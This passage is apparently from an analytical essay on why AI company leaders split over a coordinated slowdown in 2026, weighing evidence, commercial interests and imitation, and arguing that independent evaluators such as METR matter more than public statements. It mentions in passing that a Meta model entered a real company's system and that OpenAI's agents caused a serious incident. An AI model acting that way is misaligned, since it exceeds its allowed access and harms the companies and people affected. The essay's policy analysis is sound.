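New evidence best explains why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down when he did. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By the summer of 2026 there were real incidents to study. His change of mind was also awkward for his company, which had just spent months defending the opposite policy on pausing and was preparing to sell shares.

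But Zuckerberg and Huang had seen the same incidents, and one of Meta's own models had entered a real company's system, so evidence alone doesn't explain why some leaders changed their minds and others did not. Their interests fit that division better. A coordinated slowdown tends to keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei wrote that it need not sacrifice their commercial advantage, and he told an audience that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value current AI could provide. A lab with a leading model could earn well during a slowdown, while Meta would have more trouble catching up and Nvidia might sell fewer chips.

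Interests do not explain everyone's position, though. xAI was also trying to catch up, and Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. An opinion that serves someone's interests can also be correct. An outsider can't judge whether a slowdown is needed from Huang's interest in selling chips or Amodei's interest in staying ahead.

Imitation probably explains little of why the labs hold this concern, and more of why they suddenly made it public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the July statement, so the concern existed at OpenAI well before Altman's post. Altman may have meant every word, but his endorsement within hours still gives outsiders little new evidence, because refusing would have been embarrassing after his own company's agents had caused the most serious incident. Promises that require a sacrifice are more informative. OpenAI can show within a few months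 whether it has given evaluators the access he described, and a lab that delays a profitable model gives stronger evidence of its concern than one that agrees in principle.

If the race premise is false, labs have taken risks and governments have postponed rules to beat rivals who would have accepted a deal. If it is true, a country or company that slows down alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. The simplest way to guard against both mistakes is to make it easier to see what rivals are doing, so evaluators matter more than speeches. Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, helped investigate OpenAI's incident and proposed the format of most labs' safety policies. Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown but had the better plan on this point, asking for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators".
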